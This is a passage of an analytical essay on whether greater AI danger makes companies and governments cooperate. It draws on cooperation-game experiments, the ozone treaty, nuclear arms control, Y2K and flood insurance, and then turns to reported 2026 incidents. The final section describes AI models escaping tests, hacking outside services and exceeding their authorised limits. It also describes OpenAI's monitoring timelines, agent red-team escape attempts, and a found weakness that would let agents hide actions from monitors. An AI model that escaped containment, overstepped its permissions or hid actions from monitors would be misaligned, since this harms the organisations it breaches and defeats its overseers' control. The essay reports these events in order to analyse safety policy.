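The middle column explains the collapse. An expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which reduces the player's expected loss by only €0.15, a hundredth of €15. The group as a whole gains from the same chip, because it costs €1, earns the ten players €0.50 between them and lowers their expected losses by €1.50. But each player does better to keep the money, so the group falls short.

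An extra chip is worth its cost to the buyer only if €15 divided by the width of the range is more than €0.95, so the range must be narrower than about 15.8 chips. Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 and a range of 20, which is consistent with the theory.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If the loss might be anything from €10 to €20, with every amount equally likely, the average is still €15, so a player who goes by averages has the same reason to buy a chip as before. In an experiment published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that this kind of uncertainty did not affect cooperation.

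AI involves both kinds. People disagree about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone or do less damage, which by this reasoning shouldn't stop them from cooperating. But they also disagree about how much caution is enough. Shah expects developers to prevent most of the danger by fixing faults as they appear, while Yudkowsky and Soares think only halting work on superintelligence would be enough. Because these views are so far apart, each developer can tell itself that one more month of testing would hardly change the odds.

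Pichai could answer that a large enough danger overcomes the uncertainty, and the formula supports this. With a threshold between 100 and 200 chips, a loss above €95 would make the last expensive chip worth buying, provided the other players bought their share. That is a little over six times the loss in the experiment, and human extinction would be a greater loss still. But wider uncertainty requires a greater danger. Everyone buying nothing would also remain a stable outcome, because a player who expects the others to buy nothing can't reach the threshold alone.

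Agreeing on a safe target does not solve the problem either. Players could propose a group target and pledge their own contributions before buying chips. When the threshold was certain, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When players knew only that it was between 100 and 200, just 18% did. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that if the threat of catastrophe is too uncertain to deter countries, countries need to create their own penalties, such as trade restrictions.

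Uncertainty about the threshold does less damage when people play repeatedly and can see what others have done. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game with 240 people, in which groups that missed the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money. When the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $240, groups had a 42% chance of avoiding catastrophe on average, compared with almost none in the widest range of the one-round game. AI developers also deal with one another repeatedly, although they cannot see each other's precautions as clearly as the players saw each other's payments. The paper also cites earlier evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

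### A warning in the middle of the game

Pichai expects people to respond as the danger becomes clear, which is different from knowing about it from the start. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this by first telling some groups that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, then giving them a narrower range after the fifth round. The table shows how many groups paid in at least $120, the middle of every range.

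| What the groups knew | Share that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Vague warning: $84 to $156 | 40% |
| Precise warning: $108 to $132 | 70% |

The vague warning had almost no effect. The precise one seems to have helped, although with ten groups in each row, the difference between 30% and 70% could be chance. Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe. On average, the ten groups fell short of it by less than $2 a person.

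A second experiment comes closer to a rising danger, because people learned from the warning that the threshold was nearer than they had thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people into groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens. Some groups at first believed they needed between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that they would need between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

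People responded to the warnings, paying more in the second half than groups that had known about a high threshold all along. But only 28% of the groups with the less precise warning and 36% of those with the more precise one reached 150 tokens, compared with 64% of groups that had known from the start that they needed exactly 150.

The groups that received a warning had little time left. In the remaining five rounds, five players each giving the maximum of 4 tokens per round could add only 100. A group that had given 60 tokens by halfway, about what the researchers' model predicts for cooperative players, needed 90 more. The warning worked, but it came so late that nearly every player had to give the maximum in nearly every round. This is a small-scale version of the difficulty that pessimists raise about AI.

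The warning was still useful. All the groups with the more precise warning contributed at least 100 tokens, which would have kept them safe if the threshold had been where they first expected it. Of the groups that never got a warning, 80% contributed that much.

Groups also cooperated less when they had to sacrifice more, even without any uncertainty. Every group that knew it needed exactly 100 tokens, or half of its money, reached the target. When groups knew they needed 150, or three-quarters of their money, more than a third failed. If a more dangerous AI also requires precautions that demand more sacrifice, this could cancel out some of the extra willingness to cooperate.

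### What a prize would change

Nobody in these games could win a prize by getting ahead of the others. A player who paid nothing kept at most the money they started with, whereas an AI developer that cuts precautions might make a fortune.

Suppose the original game offered a prize for refusing to pay, and one player's €20 will decide whether the group reaches its target. If he pays, he ends with €20. If he refuses and the danger is 90%, he keeps €4 on average, so a prize he could keep after the catastrophe would tempt him if it was worth more than €16. If the catastrophe would destroy the prize too, it would have to be worth more than €160, because he would have only a one in ten chance of keeping it. When the danger is 50%, any prize would tempt him, because without it he can expect €20 whether he pays or refuses.

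This supports Pichai's argument, since an AI that killed everyone would also destroy what the winner hoped to gain. But it applies only to a player whose own choice decides the outcome, which isn't the case for a firm that is sure its rival will race.

In the games, careful players could also make up for a careless one. If one member of a group of six paid nothing, the other five could still reach €120 by paying €24 each. Careful AI companies can't always do the same, because one reckless company might cause a disaster on its own.

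In other respects, the games may understate how much people would cooperate. The players were anonymous, could not punish anyone and stood to lose only a modest sum. Governments can inspect and fine companies, and people may try harder to save their lives than to save €20. But everyone in the games knew the odds or the range, believed them and could contribute directly. Most people have no AI project to slow down, so they can act on their fear mainly by pressuring governments.

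### Messages about AI risk

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that people's perception of risk predicts their support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. This fits Pichai's claim, but a correlation can't show that making people more afraid would change their views on policy. People who already favour regulation may be more likely to call AI dangerous.

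One experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a fearful, hopeful or mixed message about catastrophic AI risk, or to a control group. The fearful message raised people's perception of the risk the most. All three messages increased support for regulation, but the hopeful one increased it most because it also made people think regulation would work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

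So support for regulation did not grow most among the people who became most alarmed. This partly supports Pichai, who combined a warning with optimism. But the hopeful message worked by persuading people that a particular kind of action would help, while Pichai was optimistic about humanity in general and did not name a measure that people could support.

The size of a danger may also matter less than how close it feels. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect human extinction with their own lives. If so, the public may demand protection for jobs and children first, and laws written for those purposes might do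 little to prevent a catastrophe.

Warning of both near and distant dangers may work better. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups the consultancy held in July and August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. The most persuasive message began with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, then turned to the attack, and finally to future catastrophes. It worked with conservatives and liberals, and with men and women. But the participants were not a random sample, and dial tests record only how people react while they listen, so they can't show whether concern lasts a month, let alone the years it can take to negotiate a treaty.

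Support may also already be too high for messages to raise it much. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely US voters that the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, ran in June, a month before the attack. In that poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, while players in the cooperation games had to pay with their own money. A better way to test Pichai's claim would be to tell people about a greater danger from AI and then measure how much they were willing to give up to reduce it.

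## What past dangers show

Players in the cooperation games risked a few dozen euros. Governments and companies have faced shared dangers that cost billions to prevent, so their record is better evidence of what people do when the stakes are high. The table compares five cases.

| Danger | When specialists knew | What made others feel it | How long the response took | Was it binding? | What decided the cost |
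|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | Fear of skin cancer, then the Antarctic "hole" of 1985 | 13 years to a treaty | Yes, with trade penalties | Industry found substitutes |
| Nuclear weapons | By 1944 | Hiroshima in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 | 18 years from Hiroshima to a partial test ban | Yes, but it didn't limit arsenals | Disarming meant trusting a rival |
| Climate change | 1896 in theory, with a consensus much later | Gradual warming | Over a century to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 | Only for richer countries | Fossil fuels powered most of the economy |
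| Covid-19 | Long before 2020 | Mass deaths in early 2020 | Weeks for lockdowns, a year for vaccines, five years for a treaty | Mostly within each country | Lockdowns halted daily life |
| Year-2000 computer fault | 1970s | A fixed deadline | Over 20 years, with most of the work in the last few | No treaty was necessary | Owners could repair their own systems |

Greater danger does not reliably lead to greater cooperation. The year-2000 computer fault was less dangerous than nuclear weapons, but programmers repaired nearly every important computer in time, while the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing for more than two decades after the Cuban missile crisis.

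### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and scientists had linked its loss to skin cancer in 1971. Americans responded by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). An executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was speculative, but the government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. People could easily picture skin cancer, and they gave up little by switching to another deodorant.

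Other countries were much less willing to act. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that European governments wanted to protect their chemical companies. Benedick (2005), *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, describes his finding an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. An Indian diplomat told him that ozone was a "rich man's problem". American concern also faded. Little happened in the two years after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, and in 1982 American delegates said they would not have banned the aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

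In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Formal negotiations began in December 1986, and dozens of countries signed the Montreal Protocol nine months later, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).

Accounts differ on how much the hole contributed to the agreement. The Canadian policy institute IISD, in *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, credits the discovery with spurring governments to agree on controls, and Sunstein thinks its vividness changed the politics. But Benedick points out that most scientists considered the hole an anomaly during the talks, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had a natural cause. They did not establish that CFCs were responsible until March 1988, six months after the signing. Both accounts may be right, since a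 frightening discovery can move voters before scientists can explain it. In that case, the hole would have helped bring about an agreement before anyone could show that it had harmed people, which is encouraging for Pichai's argument.

Scientists also nearly missed this warning. Benedick explains that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level without visibly affecting ozone, and that the collapse began only when chlorine passed about two parts per billion. Until then, anyone who judged the danger by the damage would have seen no reason to worry. The operators of American and Japanese satellites did not raise the alarm because they had programmed their computers to reject readings so far below what the models predicted. The British scientists hesitated to publish because their own results seemed unbelievable.

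Money probably mattered as much as fear. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the president's Council of Economic Advisers expected ozone loss to cause more than five million extra deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The council concluded that preventing those deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Sunstein argues that the United States had so much to lose that it would have gained from making the cuts even if no other country did, which means ozone was not a collective action problem for the United States.

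A greater danger can turn a collective action problem into a case like this. Suppose a country loses 10 by restraining itself and prevents 100 of harm worldwide, 5 of it at home. A selfish government refuses. If the harm is ten times as great, restraint prevents 50 of harm at home, which exceeds the 10 lost, so the government acts without waiting for anyone else. This supports Pichai, because it requires no trust between rivals. But it works only if the country's own restraint prevents harm. A country protects some ozone with every tonne of CFCs it doesn't release, but if it stops building AI while its rival continues, it may prevent no harm, however great the danger.

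Companies also came to see a treaty as good business. DuPont began to support international controls in 1986, after it and other American producers made progress on safe substitutes. Sunstein thinks the exact reasons are unclear, but CFCs were not especially profitable, and American companies could expect to sell the replacements. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join so that production would not move to countries that stayed out.

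The negotiators discouraged countries from staying out by restricting trade between members and non-members. In an interview for ADST, which collects the memories of American diplomats, a participant in the talks recalls that industrialised countries accounted for 90% of CFC consumption in 1987. A treaty could therefore achieve a lot before poorer countries had to cut anything, and its members later set up a fund to help those countries make their cuts.

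The original treaty was too weak to solve the problem. It required only a 50% cut by 1999, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010), and scientists soon found that merely stabilising chlorine would make the ozone loss over Antarctica permanent. But the treaty was designed to be revised as new evidence emerged, which *Climate Change Negotiations* describes as perhaps its greatest strength. Expert panels reviewed the science, and governments expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. The United States and the European Union ended nearly all production and imports of CFCs by 1996, according to Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. An inadequate first agreement on AI could also succeed if there were enough time to revise it.

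### What fear of nuclear war achieved

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed what a nuclear weapon could do to a city. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative, told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He proposed that an international authority control dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country, after which the United States would give up its bombs.

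The Soviet Union did not trust that promise and wanted the American bombs destroyed first. The two sides haggled until the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949, according to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*.

BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* suggests that a spectacular new technology and a sense of crisis can make people consider ideas that would normally seem naive, but getting governments to commit to those ideas is harder. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the debate over nuclear weapons from 1944 to 1951. They warn in the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that support for radical control can be "tenuous and cynical". A government may praise a plan because it expects its rival to reject it. So if leaders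 call for global control of AI after a frightening event, their speeches will be weak evidence that they would accept inspectors.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 looks more like what Pichai has in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, and their leaders had to wait hours for each other's messages. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

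But the crisis was only one cause of the test ban. People had campaigned against radioactive fallout since the 1950s, and formal talks had begun in 1958, so the crisis gave new momentum to an existing proposal. The countries that signed also gave up fairly little, because they could keep testing underground. France and China refused to sign, and both tested bombs in the atmosphere later in the 1960s.

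The world had about 30,000 nuclear warheads in 1962 and about 70,000 in 1986. The SALT agreements of the 1970s between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers. Even ControlAI, a campaign group that presents the agreements as a model for AI, concedes in *Cold War to Code War* that they "did not fully succeed" in reducing arsenals. The deepest cuts came as the Cold War ended and the two countries had less reason to fear each other. Fear had persuaded them to reduce the chance of an accident, which required little sacrifice from either, but not to give up the weapons. By analogy, rival AI powers might agree to share emergency information long before they agree to slow down.

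### When safety is expensive

Like ozone depletion, climate change is a problem that no country can solve alone, caused by invisible gases that stay in the atmosphere for a long time. But the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first treaty to set binding limits on greenhouse gases, took eight years to enter into force. It set no limits for China or India, and the United States never ratified it.

Sunstein's explanation is again self-interest. Influential American studies found that the treaty would cost the United States much more than the country would gain, even if every other member complied. Sunstein does not endorse those figures, and he thinks a better agreement would benefit the world. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein had underestimated a more basic difference between the two problems, because far more human activities contribute to climate change than to ozone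 depletion. Banning CFCs meant changing certain products, whereas fossil fuels powered cars, factories and most of the electricity supply.

So many industries use AI that a general ban would be closer to giving up fossil fuels. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so limiting that training would be closer to regulating CFC producers, and businesses could keep the AI they already had. The comparison with CFCs would fail if ordinary companies later became able to train dangerous models.

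Climate policy also shows that alarm can help indirectly. Worried governments subsidised solar power when it was expensive, which helped manufacturers make it so cheap that many countries now build it to save money. Alarm about AI might similarly lead to funding for safety research that makes a safer system as useful as one built recklessly. But solar power took decades to become this cheap, and the planet kept warming in the meantime.

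Covid-19 brought a faster response. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators began authorising vaccines within the year. Governments also closed schools and businesses, which showed that a society can make great sacrifices at short notice, though most governments waited until the virus was already spreading in their own countries.

Countries were slower to help one another. COVAX, a programme to supply vaccines worldwide, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered less than half. Governments adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025 and left its rules on sharing virus samples and vaccines for later. Countries have more reason to buy vaccines for themselves than to promise to share them, because sharing mainly protects others. Slowing down AI is more like sharing vaccines than buying them, at least for a country that believes it is ahead.

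### The year-2000 fault and the preparedness paradox

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Some specialists warned about this in the 1970s, but companies and governments did most of the repairs in the late 1990s, at a cost usually estimated in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Several things made the work easier than controlling AI would be. Everybody knew the deadline. Engineers could settle arguments about whether a computer was at risk by setting its clock forward to see if it failed. A bank could protect itself by repairing its software, whatever its competitors did, and could expect to lose customers if it didn't.

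After repairs in the 1990s, the new year brought few serious failures, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes a danger look overstated. Shariatmadari's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the year-2000 fault among predicted disasters that never happened, so the lack of failures has become a reason to doubt warnings about AI.

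An example shows the size of the mistake. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. A false danger never causes a disaster, and a real one causes a disaster 90% of the time if nobody prepares but only 10% of the time if people do. If people prepare and nothing happens, the chance that the danger was real is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47.

The quiet outcome should therefore lower the estimate only from 50% to 47%. Someone who forgets about the preparations would lower it to 9% and take the next warning much less seriously.

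The sceptics can point to Italy and Russia, which prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious problems. This suggests some of the American spending was unnecessary. But Russia relied less on computers, and both countries could use software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. The fault also caused errors where people missed it. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome because its computer miscalculated the women's ages.

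The ozone treaty has met the same reaction. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* claims that the threat was far less serious than people had said. Scientists can answer with their measurements of the ozone collapse over Antarctica and the later fall in chlorine levels.

AI developers have no comparable gauge of catastrophic risk. If a company delays a dangerous model and nothing happens, its competitors can say the delay was pointless. The company could use the engineers' method by testing a copy of the model without safeguards in a secure setting and publishing how the copy behaved. This would show people what the safeguards had prevented, but the test could be dangerous.

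### How quickly alarm fades

Alarm may fade even when everyone believes the danger is real. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked flood insurance in American communities after large floods. Insurance is a good measure of concern because people pay for it each year. Its price barely changed after a flood, and official maps already showed which homes were at risk, so homeowners learned little from a new flood that they could not have known before.

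In communities hit by a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its pre-flood level the following year. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. These are relative increases, so in a town where 100 households had insurance, a major flood led only about nine more to buy it.

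People who had only seen a flood on the news reacted less. In places that weren't flooded but shared a local television market with a place that was, the increase was a third as large and lasted six years. The increase was no larger when the two places had similar flood histories, which should have made the news more relevant. Expensive floods also had no more effect than cheap ones.

When another flood hit the same community, the rise and fall repeated. This weakens the hope that a series of small AI accidents will gradually build concern, though voters and officials may learn differently than homeowners do.

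Gallagher suggests that residents may forget earlier floods or that newcomers may never learn about them. Insurance fell faster in growing communities, which supports the second explanation, but he found no clear difference between counties with high and low migration. Both explanations could apply to AI, since staff leave companies and elections replace ministers. Gallagher (2014) also compares the floods, which were spread over decades, with a study of cancer cases that all occurred within three years, and notes that homeowners seem less able to use information from long ago. People might therefore learn more from several AI incidents in one year than from the same number spread over 20 years.

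One remedy Gallagher discusses is insurance that renews automatically or lasts several years, so that people stay covered after their fear has passed. A law can likewise keep a country's protections in place. The American aerosol ban remained in force after some of the government's own delegates had come to regret it. But frightened people can also choose badly. Gallagher notes that some homeowners may buy too much insurance after a flood, and a law written in a panic about AI could be hard to undo.

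Speed helps for the same reason. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. If concern about an AI accident faded as concern about these floods did, a nine-year negotiation would end after the public had stopped caring.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

Humanity's survival of every past danger may be weaker evidence than it seems for Pichai's faith that it will rise to the next one, because only survivors can look back on their history. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the worst risks look smaller than they are.

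In their example, a disaster has a 50% chance of happening over some period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if it does. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 would have no disaster, 5 would have a disaster that people survive, and 45 would have one that kills everyone. People would still be alive in 55 worlds, and only 5 of those, or 9%, would have a disaster in their past. If people took 9% as the real chance, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If the disaster always killed everyone, no one would ever find one in their past, however likely it had been.

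In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the conclusion. He agrees that nobody can observe their own extinction but argues that survival is itself evidence. He compares it to estimating a coin's bias while a dog that sometimes barks when the coin lands heads stays quiet throughout. Someone who has counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence, and the share of heads is still a good estimate of its bias. Similarly, long survival suggests that deadly events are rare, which offsets survivors' inability to see the fatal ones. The observed rate of disasters over many periods is therefore a reliable guide to the true rate.

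A post called *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. Suppose people beforehand thought humanity was equally likely to have a 1% or a 90% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction. Having survived, they should put the probability of the 1% case at 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.90), or about 1.1%.

Thomas's reply is convincing, but survival can still be weak evidence when the record is short. If the chance of a fatal nuclear war were 1% a year, humanity would have a 45% chance of lasting 80 years, compared with 92% if the yearly chance were 0.1%. Surviving for 80 years therefore only doubles the odds in favour of the lower risk. The difference matters because a 1% yearly risk adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century, compared with about 10% for a 0.1% risk. Survival does count strongly against a risk of 5% a year, because humanity would then have had less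 than a 2% chance of lasting 80 years.

The record for AI is even shorter, since nobody has yet built a system that could clearly have destroyed humanity. Humanity's much longer history can't make up for this. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used that history in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to estimate the highest plausible risk from natural causes, but they deliberately excluded dangers that people create.

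Near misses are more informative because survivors can count them. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* doubts that past asteroids or volcanoes seriously threatened the whole species, since scientists know of few, if any, near misses with extinction. Counting near misses works less well for dangers that people keep secret. American officials did not learn until decades after the Cuban missile crisis that Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons at the time.

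People also choose which parts of the record to cite. The trade site that expanded Pichai's argument cited the ozone treaty and other successes, but not Kyoto or the Baruch Plan. However, the well-known cases could also understate how often prevention succeeds, because a danger that people deal with early enough may never become famous.

### Which advantages AI has

Five cases are too few for a statistical rule, and they differ in many ways at once. Still, people acted most thoroughly when they gained from acting alone and could afford the remedy. Other features made cooperation easier to start or maintain:

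| Feature | Where it helped | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone pays | American CFC cuts, year-2000 repairs | For faults that drive customers away, but seldom for slowing down |
| An affordable substitute | CFC replacements | Not yet for the most capable models |
| Few producers | CFCs | Yes, for now |
| Outsiders can check | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Partly, because large data centres are easier to see than what runs in them |
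| A clear deadline or measurement | Year-2000 repairs, ozone readings | No |
| A penalty for staying out | Montreal's trade restrictions | It could, through the supply of chips |

The table omits the level of danger because it does not predict the result in these cases. Nuclear weapons threatened far more people than faulty computers did, but disarmament required countries to trust each other in a way that repairing computers did not. This doesn't refute Pichai, since the nuclear powers might have taken even fewer precautions if they had been less afraid. But widespread fear of a dangerous technology can last for decades without making its owners give it up.

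AI's strongest advantage for coordination is that it involves few companies and chip suppliers, but that may change if training becomes cheaper. Its most serious disadvantages are that it has no substitute and that there is no agreed measure of its danger.

Governments can change some of these conditions. Sunstein believes the 1978 aerosol ban gave American companies a strong incentive to develop alternatives to CFCs and left them with less to lose from an international treaty. A modest early rule on AI could have a similar effect if it rewarded developers for finding safer ways to build useful systems, because each one would leave them with less to lose from a stricter rule later.

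## How companies, governments and the public reacted to the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 are the most direct test of Pichai's argument so far, because ozone depletion and the year-2000 fault can only suggest how people would respond to a danger from AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. By August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), frontier developers faced growing scrutiny because their models had escaped safeguards during testing.

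The events of 2026 don't clearly show whether people respond to high risk, as Pichai expects, or only to a visible accident. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down that summer: the attack, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. A reaction to either would support Pichai's view, but only a reaction to the attack would support the other, and some of what companies and governments did that year had begun before the attack.

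### Calls for a way to slow down

On 28 July employees of frontier developers published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that 1,134 people signed on the first day, including chief executives and chief scientists. The total eventually reached 1,386. Well-known signers listed by Willison include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now works at Safe Superintelligence. The letter therefore had the support of senior people with real influence over the most advanced models.

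The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly supports the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, but points out that it is for the ability to slow down later, not for a change of pace now. Signing therefore required very little sacrifice, since a developer could support the letter and keep training at full speed.

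The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that industry leaders increasingly agreed that progress might soon require a slowdown, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios attributed this shift to unsettling advances in AI capabilities over the summer, which suggests that the attack was only part of the cause.

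Amodei was already alarmed in June, when he compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. According to The Decoder, he wanted qualified outsiders to test every frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw a model that failed, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. He based the proposal on his company's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability had unsettled the cybersecurity industry.

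On 12 September Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for outside evaluators to work inside each developer, for companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic's one immediate commitment was to the evaluators, the only one of the three steps that a company could take alone. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In June Amodei had asked governments to inspect models, and by September he was asking the industry to control its speed. The incidents may have influenced him, but he already believed that AI was dangerous.

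### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI did more than sign letters. Over the summer and autumn it halted several kinds of work:

| What OpenAI stopped | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The July attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run of this kind | The same | Until 28 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model reached the internet in September | 11 days |
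| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns | Cancelled |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. If cheating earns the reward, the model can learn to cheat. The model often has tools and a computer during training, so a fault can do damage before training ends.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed while it waited. Immediately after the attack, it stopped frontier models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. It put stronger barriers around code its models had written and redesigned its networks so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI said the work had brought "great cost and delays".

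OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every model that used tools. Automatic detectors now examine a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which check what the model did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

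On that timetable, staff would stop a runaway agent about an hour after the detectors picked it up, whereas in July the FBI reportedly heard of the attack before OpenAI noticed it. By OpenAI's own estimate, the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. This gives some support to the economists who expect safety to take a growing share of AI spending, although the figure applies only to the monitored work.

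The improvements did not prevent another escape. In September, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. To test the defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. But OpenAI did not find a route that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

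One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February without realising it was a security risk, but had not yet released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the risk, which also made many other organisations safer.

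These events partly support Shah. OpenAI noticed the failures, looked for the causes, fixed what it found and published much of what it learned. But the fixes also have to last, and models were still getting out after a major security overhaul. On 22 October, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the patches.

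The pauses were also short, at two weeks and 11 days, or 25 days in total. If AI capability doubles every four months, 25 days is about a fifth of one doubling, and OpenAI lost less than that because other research continued. A pause can reassure a company's rivals only if they can see when it begins and ends. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, so for three weeks any competitor or government trying to match the pause would have been responding to one that was already over.

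Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and postponed its plan to sell shares to the public. The clearest sign that alarm is changing business would be a company giving up a model it could have sold at a profit, and this comes close. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. It had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, and few customers would want an assistant like that.

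OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the earlier version, on 3 September, two days after rating its hacking ability "Critical", the highest level on the company's own scale. The public version, however, refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. The alarm delayed particular models, but customers kept buying the hardware to train and run more of them. In late August the chipmaker Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for its next quarter, up from $96 billion in the one before.

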